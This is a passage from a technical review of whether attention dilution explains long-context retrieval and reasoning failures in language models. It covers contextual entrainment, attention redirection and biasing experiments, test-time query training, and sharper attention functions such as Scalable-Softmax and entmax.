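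The position gap also doesn't explain the last column of the table from Du and colleagues. In that experiment, the whitespace came before the problem and the question came right after the problem, so the distance between problem and question never changed. Accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 points. The whitespace may itself have hurt accuracy here too, and a version with ordinary text before the problem would have tested this.

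Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. Du and colleagues used visible essays unrelated to the questions, and Llama's score fell 21.4 points at 7,500 tokens. But the essays also separated the problem from its answer options. The two studies therefore leave open whether ordinary text lowers MMLU accuracy when the problem and options stay together.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* comes close to running the missing test for school math. All nine models solved 86% to 100% of 50 problems when the complete problem came last, after up to 64,000 tokens of other problems with solutions. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% with 8,000 tokens and 94% with 64,000. The samples were too small to detect a loss of a few percentage points, but they would have shown a large effect of length alone.

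The errors in that study also suggest that the models had more trouble selecting the right problem than reasoning about it. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers from the first five models matched the answer to another problem in the context, compared with only 22% when it was at the end. The models seem to have answered the wrong problem, possibly because they failed to attend to the right one or misjudged which one the prompt meant.

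### Why reasoning may suffer more than retrieval

Liu's retrieval task takes very little computation because the model only has to copy a number. To answer an MMLU question, the model has to combine many words of the problem with the answer options and with what it learned in training. A disturbance that leaves copying intact could still disrupt this longer computation, so perfect retrieval under neutral filler does not guarantee good reasoning.

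Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and that longer prompts shortened it by as much as 50%. On 30 olympiad-level math problems, with 50 attempts at each, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems.

Shorter reasoning could explain why hard problems suffered most. The experiment does not show this directly, because something else might have caused both the shorter reasoning and the errors. But a few hundred weak tokens are too few to dilute attention much through their number alone, so the early part of the effect probably has a cause other than dilution.

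### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

A distractor may also influence the answer without taking attention from the target in the heads that retrieve it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes "contextual entrainment", a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its prompt.

Researchers gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a short irrelevant context, followed by a general-knowledge question such as which continent Greece is on. The context was a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". In every case, the word from the context became a more likely answer, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100, though its starting probability was usually very low. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

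To find the attention heads responsible, the team then used an optimization procedure to select a small set whose removal would most favor the right answer over the distractor. They tested the result on facts outside the training set. For questions about capital cities, the procedure selected 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the effect of setting these heads' output to zero. The output score is the number the model computes for a word before converting all the scores into probabilities.

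| Heads in use | Distractor's output score without context | With context | Distractor's average rank without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.75 | 12.99 | 1,756.7 | 37.5 |
| All except the 36 | 7.87 | 8.01 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |

The context raised the distractor's score by more than 4 points with all heads in use, but by only 0.14 without the 36 heads. Removing these heads had little effect on other tasks, lowering accuracy on spelling correction and translation by at most 3 points.

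However, the right capital ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment pushed the model toward a wrong word without causing errors. The margin was smaller for other kinds of fact. For questions about the color of a fruit's inside, the right color outscored the distractor by an average of 0.97 when the context was distracting, which makes the right color only about 2.6 times as likely.

Switching off a head removes what it adds to the residual stream but does not change how the other heads in its layer divide their attention. The result therefore suggests that distractors can influence the answer through separate heads, even if the retrieval heads attend mostly to the target. This would be a failure after retrieval, though it would still involve attention heads.

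The strength of the effect in long-context retrieval is uncertain. The contexts in these tests were at most a sentence long and contained no target. In a retrieval task, the right answer is also in the prompt, so entrainment should raise its probability too. Liu's neutral filler allows a rough check, because one version was made of random numbers and so filled the context with possible wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B still almost always gave the right code, so their presence alone evidently did not override a clear match between the question and the target.

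In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. For example, a model that has read "Paris is part of France" is more likely to repeat that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect was weaker in larger models, which may help them resist distractors. Niu and colleagues had found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, but Liu and Chu also identified a shared set, which makes up 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching these heads off reduced entrainment without lowering task performance.

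### Attention on the right passage, but a wrong answer

Checking where a model's attention went when it answered wrongly is the most direct way to look for failures after retrieval. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) checked this in vision-language models that read text as images. When the models answered wrongly, their attention to the evidence still rose sharply in the middle and later layers and stayed well above their attention to other parts of the image. Attention to the evidence was almost as high as when they answered correctly. The paper concludes that the models often locate the evidence without using it.

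In a long context, the target can receive more attention than other text and still receive little of the total. If each of 50 target tokens gets ten times as much attention as each of 9,950 other tokens, the target's attention mass is still only about 0.05. The similarity in attention to the target between right and wrong answers is better evidence, because a lack of attention can hardly explain the errors if the correct answers had little more of it. But measurements for whole layers can hide differences in the few heads that do the retrieval.

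In *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens*, Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in text models. Each question required two facts from a long context, for example that Nancy is 92 and that Quinn is 77 years younger. As the context grew, the models often left one of the facts out of their written reasoning, even though some of their attention had gone to it. The team used the attention weights to select up to ten statements from the context, then added those statements to the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 14% to 57%.

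Much of that gain did not depend on what the model attended to while reasoning. When the team instead selected statements by how much attention they received from random tokens, accuracy still reached 48%. The facts were short "magic messages" hidden in unrelated text, so they may have attracted attention by being out of place. Results on more realistic questions were mixed. At the same length, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 29% to 45% on MuSiQue but only from 68% to 69% on HotpotQA.

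The team also tried to separate missing facts from faulty reasoning. When the prompt repeated the required facts after the long context, the model regained about 85% of its short-context performance. Most of the loss therefore came from the model failing to bring the facts into its reasoning. The team suggests that dispersed attention caused the remaining 15% shortfall, but did not test this.

Studies of AI memory systems sometimes report that the systems fail to use evidence far more often than they fail to find it. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems that answer questions about a user's past conversations. When the systems failed, the evidence was retrievable about ten times as often as it was missing. A separate search program determined what was retrievable, so a language model that gave the evidence no attention would still count as having failed to use it.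 We can therefore learn little from this ratio about what happens after the model attends to the target.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the right answer itself, which is more informative than looking for its location. Their prompts assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler after each assignment, and asked for the first key's word. Qwen2.5-3B usually failed even when each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, and in most of its errors it named another word from the set of possible answers. In those cases, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

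Information about the right word had therefore often reached the last token, but the model chose a different word. A probe trained on failed answers can learn to discount a strong competitor, while the model's own output layer applies the same weights to every prompt. The result does not show how much attention the target received. Competition for attention could have produced a weak copy of the right word alongside a stronger copy of the wrong one.

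More filler also made it harder for the probe to recover the right word. With 512 tokens in each gap, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's accuracy on the same kind of error fell to 39%. Less of the target's content was reaching the final layer in a usable form, so a failure after retrieval cannot fully explain the errors at that length.

To locate the errors, Karim and colleagues inserted the output of individual components from successful runs into failed ones. In three model families, late attention layers tended to restore the right word, while late feedforward layers pushed the answer away from it. Since attention output from a successful run could repair a failed one, attention had not delivered the same content in the failed run. Both attention and later processing therefore seem to have contributed to these errors, at least in artificial tasks with short keys and single-word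 answers.

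## What happens when attention in a trained model is pushed back to the target?

Models often give the target little attention when they answer wrongly, but this correlation does not show that the low attention causes the errors. A poor query from the lower layers, for example, could cause both. A stronger test is to change attention inside a trained model while keeping the prompt the same. If the errors come from too little attention on the target, adding attention there should correct some of them.

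Researchers can sharpen attention or redirect it. Sharpening multiplies every attention score by the same number, so it doesn't require knowing where the target is. Redirecting raises only the scores of the target's tokens, so someone has to identify them first. The table shows both methods applied to a head that scores the target 6, one strong distractor 7 and each of 1,000 filler tokens 0.

| Change | Target's attention mass | Strong distractor's | Filler's |
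|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Double all scores | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Add 2 points to the target | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Sharpening attention takes it away from the filler but gives it to the distractor, which has the highest score. Redirecting attention to the target helps against both the filler and the distractor, but it also makes the test much easier, because the model no longer has to find the target itself. If redirecting corrects an answer, this shows that attention can control that answer, but the original error may still have had another cause.

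### Lowering the softmax temperature

*The First Drop of Ink* tests sharpening on Llama-3.1-8B by setting the softmax temperature to 0.9, which divides every attention score by 0.9. On Natural Questions with a mixture of filler and similar distractors, sharpening lowered accuracy at every proportion of similar distractors.

The margins the team had measured in the same model predict the opposite. The share of attention on a target of 125 tokens among 128,000 filler tokens should rise from about 83% to 93%. With a tenth of the filler replaced by similar text, it should rise from 10% to 13%.

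The team thinks changing the temperature disrupts computations that depend on attention having its usual sharpness, because the model learned its weights at a temperature of 1. They expect sharpening to work only if the model can adapt to it during training.

Sharpening may also have favored the wrong text. The target's margin over similar passages was only 2 to 3 points on average, so on some questions a distractor probably had the highest score. If a distractor leads the target by 1 point, a temperature of 0.9 lowers the target's share from 0.27 to 0.25.

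This would not explain a loss in contexts made up almost entirely of filler, where the filler scored far below the target, but the attention sink could explain it. In a head where the first token has the highest score, sharpening moves attention from the target to that token. The paper does not report how much attention the target received at the lower temperature, so the result cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result covers one model, one set of questions and one temperature, and is only weak evidence against dilution.

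### Old values that compete with the current one

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of redirecting attention, tests whether models use the latest value of something that has changed during a conversation. In one dialogue, a user says that visual learning works best, and later says they prefer reading. Asked for the user's latest learning style, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". Unlike the duplicate codes in Liu's experiment, the conflicting old value does not make the question ambiguous, because the order of the updates determines the answer.

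In a simpler version, the prompt repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, with unrelated lines in between. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in prompts of 20 lines and 70% in prompts of 80. With eight, it was 51% and 38%. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Adding old values and adding unrelated text both lowered accuracy, but unrelated text did little harm when there were no old values.

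For the main experiments, the team wrote 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 of them and an old value in 589. Many of these errors may come from ambiguous wording. In half of the dialogues, the user later mentions "still thinking about" the old value, which could mean a change of mind. When the team rewrote this message to say that the old value no longer applied, Qwen's accuracy on those dialogues rose from 12.3% to 62.5%, and GPT-4o's rose from 79.7% to 98.5%.

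In another test, Qwen still gave the old value in some answers when a message explicitly called it outdated. When the team moved that message from far away to a few messages before the question, keeping the rest of the content the same, Qwen's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case.

### Finding where the wrong value wins

Guo and colleagues first checked whether the model had lost the current value. They trained a linear probe on the final layer to pick the current value from 21 candidates. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, that probability was 3% to 6%. Information about the current value had therefore reached the last token, though a probe cannot show that the model could use it.

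They then measured what share of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points and not distinguishable from zero. These are averages over all heads, so the difference could be larger in the few heads that retrieve the value.

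To look for causes, the team paired 120 failed prompts with successful versions. Each successful version kept every value in the same position but changed the variable's name in the earlier assignments, so that the old values no longer matched the question. The team then copied individual components from the successful run into the failed one. They measured the effect on the gap g, which is the output score of the current value minus that of the old value:

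recovery = 100 · (g after copying − g in the failed run) / (g in the successful run − g in the failed run)

A recovery of 100 means that copying one component restored the whole gap. The table gives the average for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Component copied from the successful run | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Residual stream in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Residual stream in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
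| Keys of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Query at the last token | 11.2% |

Copying the old assignments' keys while leaving their value vectors unchanged recovered about half of the gap. This is good evidence for dilution by competition, because it weakens the match between the question and the distractors without changing the number of tokens. Replacing the current assignment's keys made the answer worse, so those keys were evidently not the problem.

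Pythia-160M is a much smaller model, so its heads could be searched individually. Switching off the heads that most favored old values corrected 38.4% of errors on new examples, compared with 8.7% for random heads in the same layers. In one important head, the current value scored 1.70 points above the strongest old value when the model was right and 0.26 points below it when the model was wrong. In another, the corresponding margins were 1.86 and −6.31.

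When the model failed, both heads therefore gave an old value more attention than the current one, so sharpening them would make the errors worse. Guo and colleagues emphasize that several old values can together outweigh the current one. In the first head, however, the current value still received 0.40 of the attention and the strongest old value typically received about 1.3 times as much, so a single old value probably accounted for most of the rest.

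In Pythia, the repair's success also depended on what came between the update and the question. Copying the current assignment's key from a successful run corrected 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came in between, including a later mention of the old value. A good match at the time of the update was not enough to prevent errors from competing text later in the conversation.

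### Adding points to the current value

The team's main intervention changes the attention scores directly. In selected heads, at the last token of the prompt, it adds a bias β to the score of every token in the current value and subtracts β from every token in the old values:

new score = old score + β for the current value, old score − β for old values

All other scores stay the same, and the softmax then runs as usual. This multiplies the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on old values by e^(2β). The adaptive version calculates β separately for each head and prompt:

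β = (m − δ) / 2, but never below 0 or above 8

Here δ is the logarithm of the ratio before the change and m is the logarithm the team wants to reach. In most of the models m was 4, which gives the current value about 55 times as much attention as all the old values together. Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the current value, 0.30 to old values and 0.60 to everything else. Then β is 2.55, and the shares become 0.67, 0.01 and 0.32.

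The team chose the heads and settings on 240 dialogues and tested them on the other 960. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and added a message stating the current value before the question.

| Model | Bias | Accuracy before | With the bias | With a reminder instead | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
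| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

At least 98% of the answers that were right before the change stayed right. The effect depended on changing the right heads and tokens. With the adaptive bias, applying the rule to random heads lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 10 points on average, even though the rule still favored the current value. Applying it to random tokens changed accuracy by less than half a point, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy by 4 to 28 points. The team did not run the random-head test for the two models with a fixed bias.

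For Qwen2.5-14B, the team chose heads by how much more they attended to old values when the model failed, and biasing them corrected almost no errors. For the adaptive models, the team instead chose heads by how strongly a small bias in each one affected the answer. A head's attention can therefore correlate with errors without having much effect on them, though the bias in Qwen2.5-14B may also have been too weak.

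These results show that attention in a few heads can control which value the model gives. They are weaker evidence of why the model originally went wrong, because the program that locates the current value could answer the question itself. Pushing a head to attend almost entirely to the right word might also correct an error whatever its cause.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors, although the model's average attention had barely differed between right and wrong answers. The program also does not count "still thinking about" messages as updates, so in half of the dialogues the bias may have imposed one reading of an ambiguous message instead of repairing an attention failure.

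A better test of what causes the errors without intervention would raise attention on the current value only to its level in a matching dialogue that the model answers correctly. If this corrected most errors, it would be much stronger evidence that too little attention causes them than results obtained by giving the current value a 55-fold advantage.

### Errors in stronger models

More capable models handle simple updates well. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

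Guo and colleagues found errors in frontier models by making the updates depend on each other. A log listed 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, and the model had to name the parcel in one slot after the last operation. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18, and in nine others it ran out of output tokens before answering. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

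The team did not measure attention in these closed models, and the errors need not involve dilution. In one failure, Claude correctly traced a parcel back through 210 moves, then misread which slot came before it in the next move. At that rate, the full log would contain about 280 relevant moves, so a 0.2% chance of error on each move would be enough to explain Claude's 58% accuracy on the cases it finished.

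### Raising attention without locating the target

In an earlier study, *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared redirecting attention to a known target with a method that doesn't need to know where the target is. They used the 20-document questions from *Lost in the Middle* and ranked the 672 attention heads of Llama-3.2-3B by how much attention each gave the target while the model wrote its answer. Only 37 heads gave it more than a tenth of their attention.

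When the model was right, the target received an average attention mass of 0.29 in the top head, and the most-attended distractor received 0.13. When the model was wrong, the target received 0.11 and the most-attended distractor 0.20. The team counted only questions that the model could answer when given the target document alone, so the model was not simply getting the harder questions wrong.

They then raised the target's attention mass in the top 20 heads to the power 0.1 and rescaled the rest. This turns a mass of 0.11 into 0.80. To lower attention, they used a very large power, which brings the mass close to zero.

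| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, attention unchanged | 59% |
| More attention on the target | 91.6% |
| Almost no attention on the target | 32.0% |
| Target document alone | 84.7% |
| 19 distractors without the target | 27.6% |

Taking attention away from the target was nearly as harmful as deleting the target, so these few heads carry most of the information the model uses. Increasing attention more moderately in fewer than 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

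But the boosted model did better than the same model with no distractors, which scored 84.7%. Undoing dilution should at best restore that accuracy. The extra 7 points must come from something else. Perhaps the boost marks the target as important or makes the model more likely to copy the target's exact words. Some of the gain up to 84.7% could have the same source.

To raise attention on the target without identifying it, Zhu and colleagues added one fixed vector to each head's queries and another to its keys. They trained each head's pair of vectors, called focus directions, to maximize attention on the target document in short prompts. On the 20-document prompts, adding the vectors raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%.

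The target's extra attention came mainly from the attention sink. The distractors lost none, and some gained a little, so the share of attention available to the documents was not fixed.

At the highest strength, the focus directions raised the target's attention mass in the top head from 0.21 to 0.34, but accuracy fell to 45.8%. The strongest distractor by then had about the same mass as the target. This suggests that the target's lead over the strongest distractor matters more than the total attention it receives, though such a strong change may also disrupt the model in other ways.

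The benefit largely disappeared on a broader set of long-context tasks. The team tested positive and negative directions in 10 or 20 heads, for four settings in total. At 32,000 tokens, the best setting raised the average score in all five models tested, but never by more than 0.8 points. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, at least one setting improved the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model and task type (71%). If the unmodified model's score and the four settings' scores differed only by random noise, at least one setting would beat the unmodified model about 80% of the time.

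### Training the queries on each new input

Bansal and colleagues propose briefly retraining the model on each input before it answers, to widen the target's margin. Their method, query-only test-time training, processes the whole context once and stores the keys and values. It then makes 32 small updates to the matrices that produce queries. Since the keys and values do not change, the model does not have to process the context again after each update.

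The argument for this method considers a single query q and an ideal training goal, which is to maximize the target's attention mass. One training step then changes the query to

q + (η / √d) · (k − μ)

where k is the target's key, μ is the average of all keys weighted by their current attention, d is the length of a key vector and η sets the step size. The query moves toward the target's key and away from whatever the head currently attends to. The improvement is proportional to the squared distance between k and μ, so it tends to be larger when little of the attention is on the target.

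The actual method cannot use this goal, because that would require knowing where the target is. Instead, each update takes a random stretch of 128 tokens from the context and trains the model to predict each next token. The 32 stretches together cover at most about 4% of a 100,000-token context, so they usually miss a short target. Even a stretch that contains the target trains the model to predict the target's text, not to attend to it when answering the question. The proof therefore does not show that the method widens the target's margin.

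The reported gains are still large. The table compares average benchmark scores with direct answers and with reasoning that uses a similar amount of computation.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | LongBench-v2 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
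| Qwen3-1.7B | ZeroScrolls | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

Some of these gains are hard to attribute to finding a target. On GovReport, where the model summarizes a long government report, query training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.0 to 29.8. A summary draws on the whole document, so better attention to one passage probably doesn't explain the gain. Training on the text may also familiarize the model with the text's vocabulary and style, or change how the model words its answers.

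An appendix reports Qwen3-4B's attention mass on the target in the two artificial tasks, which are finding a faulty entry in a bank log and finding a bug in code.

| Task | Tokens | Accuracy, reasoning first | Target's mass | Accuracy, query training | Target's mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 | 14.4% | 0.41 |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 2.5% | 0.11 | 10.0% | 0.36 |
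| Bank log | 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |
| Code | 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code | 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 | 41.6% | 0.51 |
| Code | 7,450 | 17.2% | 0.26 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Code | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |

Query training preserved much more attention on the target in long contexts. Within each task, ranking all eight results by attention mass gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, regardless of the method. This is the best evidence that the training works through attention, at least on these tasks.

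However, attention is only part of the explanation. In the bank log, query training kept the attention mass on the target almost constant between 512 and 2,536 tokens, but accuracy fell by half. One reason may be that the model also has more operations to check in the longer log.

The absolute figures are also surprisingly high for averages over all layers and heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Zhu and colleagues found only two heads whose attention to the target exceeded 0.2, though on a different task. Bansal and colleagues report no attention measurements for the real benchmarks, which account for most of the claimed benefit.

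### Does it matter what the model trains on?

Two later studies suggest that random text is a poor choice. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, a different team (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied query-only training to LongBench-v2 and LongBench-Pro, using two models and two ranges of context length on each. Scores rose in four of the eight combinations and fell in the other four, with an average gain of 0.5 points.

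They used a stronger 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 40.4% on LongBench-v2 before any training. The version that Bansal and colleagues tested scored 27.0% with direct answers, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the benchmark's four-option questions. That version had more room to improve, so both results can be right, but the large gains evidently do not occur in every model.

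The team also trained the model more broadly, without freezing the keys and values. Training on random stretches of text lowered accuracy on LongBench-v2 from 40.4% to 38.9%. Training on a similar amount of relevant text, selected by GPT-5.5 with access to the right answers, raised accuracy to 45.9%. Training on passages the model selected itself gave smaller gains, of 0.4 to 4.6 points across the eight combinations.

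This shows that the content of the training text matters, but not that attention is the reason. The model might store facts from the relevant passages in its weights and then answer partly from memory. The team's attention maps show more attention on a selected passage after training, but they are individual examples and do not test whether the added attention improved the answers.

*EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The method selects the four chunks of the context that most help the model predict the words of the question. It then trains the queries so that attention in one middle layer puts 60% of its mass on those chunks. The model still answers from the full context. Unlike the bias of Guo and colleagues, this method redirects attention without knowledge of the answer.

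For comparison, they also used the same chunks for ordinary next-token training. The table shows scores for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Questions | No training | Next-token training on the chunks | Attention training on the chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.4 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| QASPER | 29.9 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| MultiFieldQA | 39.1 | 43.7 | 44.6 |

On HotpotQA, almost the entire gain depended on training attention directly. Next-token training alone produced about three quarters of the gain on QASPER, whose questions are about scientific papers, and more than four fifths on MultiFieldQA. Next-token training also changes attention, so those gains could still involve it, but they could equally come from the model adapting to the text or to the form of the answers.

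The models in this study had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Attention training beat query-only training on random text by 0.5 to 1.9 points on average across all six sets of questions. Training attention toward randomly chosen chunks would show how much of this benefit depends on directing attention to the right chunks.

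## Do models built with a sharper softmax stop failing?

If attention dilution causes retrieval failures, a model whose attention stays sharp in long contexts should fail less often. In *The First Drop of Ink*, sharpening the attention of an already trained model lowered its accuracy, but a model trained with a different attention function from the start can adapt its weights to that function. Some small models trained this way can find a simple target in contexts ten or more times as long as those they were trained on, where ordinary models score close to zero. They still fail when many distractors resemble the target.

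### Scaling the scores with length

Length-aware scaling multiplies every attention score by s log N, where N is the number of tokens and s is a number the model learns. With N distractors at margin m, the target's attention mass is then

mass = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − s·m))

As the context grows, the mass rises towards 1 if s·m is above 1 and falls towards 0 if it is below 1. The required margin is therefore 1/s at every length, or 2.3 points when s = 0.43.

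In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) built this factor into a 162-million-parameter model and let each head learn its own s. An earlier version of the model learned an unconstrained multiplier for each context length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. These multipliers closely followed a logarithm, so training favored sharper attention in longer contexts. Vasylenko and colleagues later had each head learn its own multipliers and found that a simple logarithm fitted many heads poorly.

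To test retrieval, Nakanishi hid sentences such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422" in long texts. The model with scaling still found most of the numbers at about ten times its training length of 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, the best head in the model with scaling usually put much of its attention on the number, but no head in the ordinary model gave it more than a negligible share.

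However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of dilution. Before the test, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training. This made the ordinary model worse even at short lengths, so some of its failures came from the unfamiliar encoding.

In *Scale-invariant attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) varied scaling and position encoding separately. They trained models of the same size on 4,000-token sequences and tested them on a similar task with three hidden numbers. The partial rotary encoding in the table leaves out the slowest rotations.

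| Position encoding | Scaling by log N | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | No | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotary | Yes | 96.5% | 27.6% | 6.4% |
| Partial rotary | No | 96.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Partial rotary | Yes | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |

Neither change was enough alone, but together they almost eliminated the failures. The last two rows differ only in the scaling, so dilution is a plausible reason for the 94-point gap at 64,000 tokens. The failure in the second row must have another cause, most likely the position encoding.

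The scaling factor is only a third larger at 64,000 tokens than at 4,000, but that can make a large difference. A target with a margin of 10 has an attention mass of 0.84 among 4,096 distractor tokens and 0.25 among 65,536. Increasing the margin by a third raises the second figure to 0.90. These models also normalized their queries and keys, which tends to limit the target's margin and may have made the unscaled versions especially vulnerable to dilution.

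Scaling treats near and distant text alike, so the most recent 100 tokens lose most of their attention as the context grows. Anson and colleagues therefore made the adjustment depend on distance. At 64,000 tokens from the query, their method multiplies a score by 4.3 and then subtracts 17.5. A score of 0 drops to −17.5, so the token gets almost no attention, while a score of 6 becomes 8.3. This version found 96.9% of the numbers at 64,000 tokens.

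The same experiments show that predicting long texts well does not guarantee good retrieval. At 64,000 tokens, a model with ALiBi had a slightly lower prediction error than the model with partial rotary encoding and scaling, but found only 0.3% of the hidden numbers.

### Giving weak tokens exactly zero

Vasylenko and colleagues replaced softmax with entmax, a function that gives a token no attention at all if its score falls below a threshold. In the version they used, a token's share is

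share = (score / 2 − τ)², or 0 if score / 2 is below τ

The threshold τ is the value that makes the shares add up to 1. If the target scores at least 2 points above every distractor, it gets all the attention, however many distractors there are. With a smaller margin m, its share never falls below (m/2)². The table applies each formula to N distractors with the same margin, using s = 0.43 for the scaled softmax. Trained models would learn different scores for each function, so the table compares only the formulas.

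| Margin | Distractor tokens | Softmax | Softmax scaled by s log N | Entmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.98 | 1 |

Vasylenko and colleagues prove in general that, under entmax, adding a token with a low enough score leaves every other token's share unchanged. But if a distractor scores 2 points above the target, the target's share falls to exactly zero and the head passes on none of the target's content. Entmax can therefore prevent dilution by large numbers of low-scoring tokens, but not a ranking failure, in which a distractor outscores the target.

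A fixed threshold can also discard tokens that the model needs. Scores usually cover a wider range in a longer context, so those tokens may fall below the threshold. The team's adaptive version multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the context's length and content, so each head can learn to sharpen or soften its attention as the text grows.

The experiments compared the functions in two settings. Very small models learned to look up values by key in sequences of 64 tokens. Larger models, with 420 million parameters, were trained on ordinary text in contexts of 2,048 tokens and then had to find a hidden number. The table shows accuracy on sequences far longer than those used in training.

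| Attention function | Key lookup, 16,384 tokens | Key lookup, 65,536 tokens | Number in repeated filler, 16,000 tokens | Number in essays, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

The results for finding a number in repeated filler support dilution by number, since the filler offers little competition and scaling alone raised accuracy from 0.8% to 75.2%. Plain entmax complicates this explanation. It can give weak tokens exactly zero weight, but it did barely better than softmax on this test and worse on key lookup at 16,384 tokens. It beat softmax by 6 to 7 points in the other two columns. Of the methods in the table that use exact zeros, only adaptive entmax made large gains, and it can also adjust its sharpness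 to the length.

All four functions did poorly when the number was in essays, which are more varied than repeated filler. All four also failed completely at sorting sequences of 512 tokens, eight times the training length. In copying sequences of 4,096 tokens, adaptive entmax scored 86.6%, about the same as softmax at 85.5%, while Scalable-Softmax scored 95.8%. Sharper attention on one target is not enough for copying and sorting, because both tasks use the whole input.

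### Three remedies for the collapse of BlockSearch

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute BlockSearch's failures in large collections to attention dilution, and they tested this diagnosis with three remedies. The first adds a learned sink, a constant in the softmax denominator that lets a head attend to nothing. The second applies length-aware scaling in all 28 layers. The third, document routing, ranks the passages by their attention scores in layer 16 and lets later layers attend only to the top 256.

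The table shows the percentage of queries answered correctly in collections of 10,000 documents. LIMIT is a set of short biographies that list what each person likes, with questions such as "Who likes Joshua trees?"

| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
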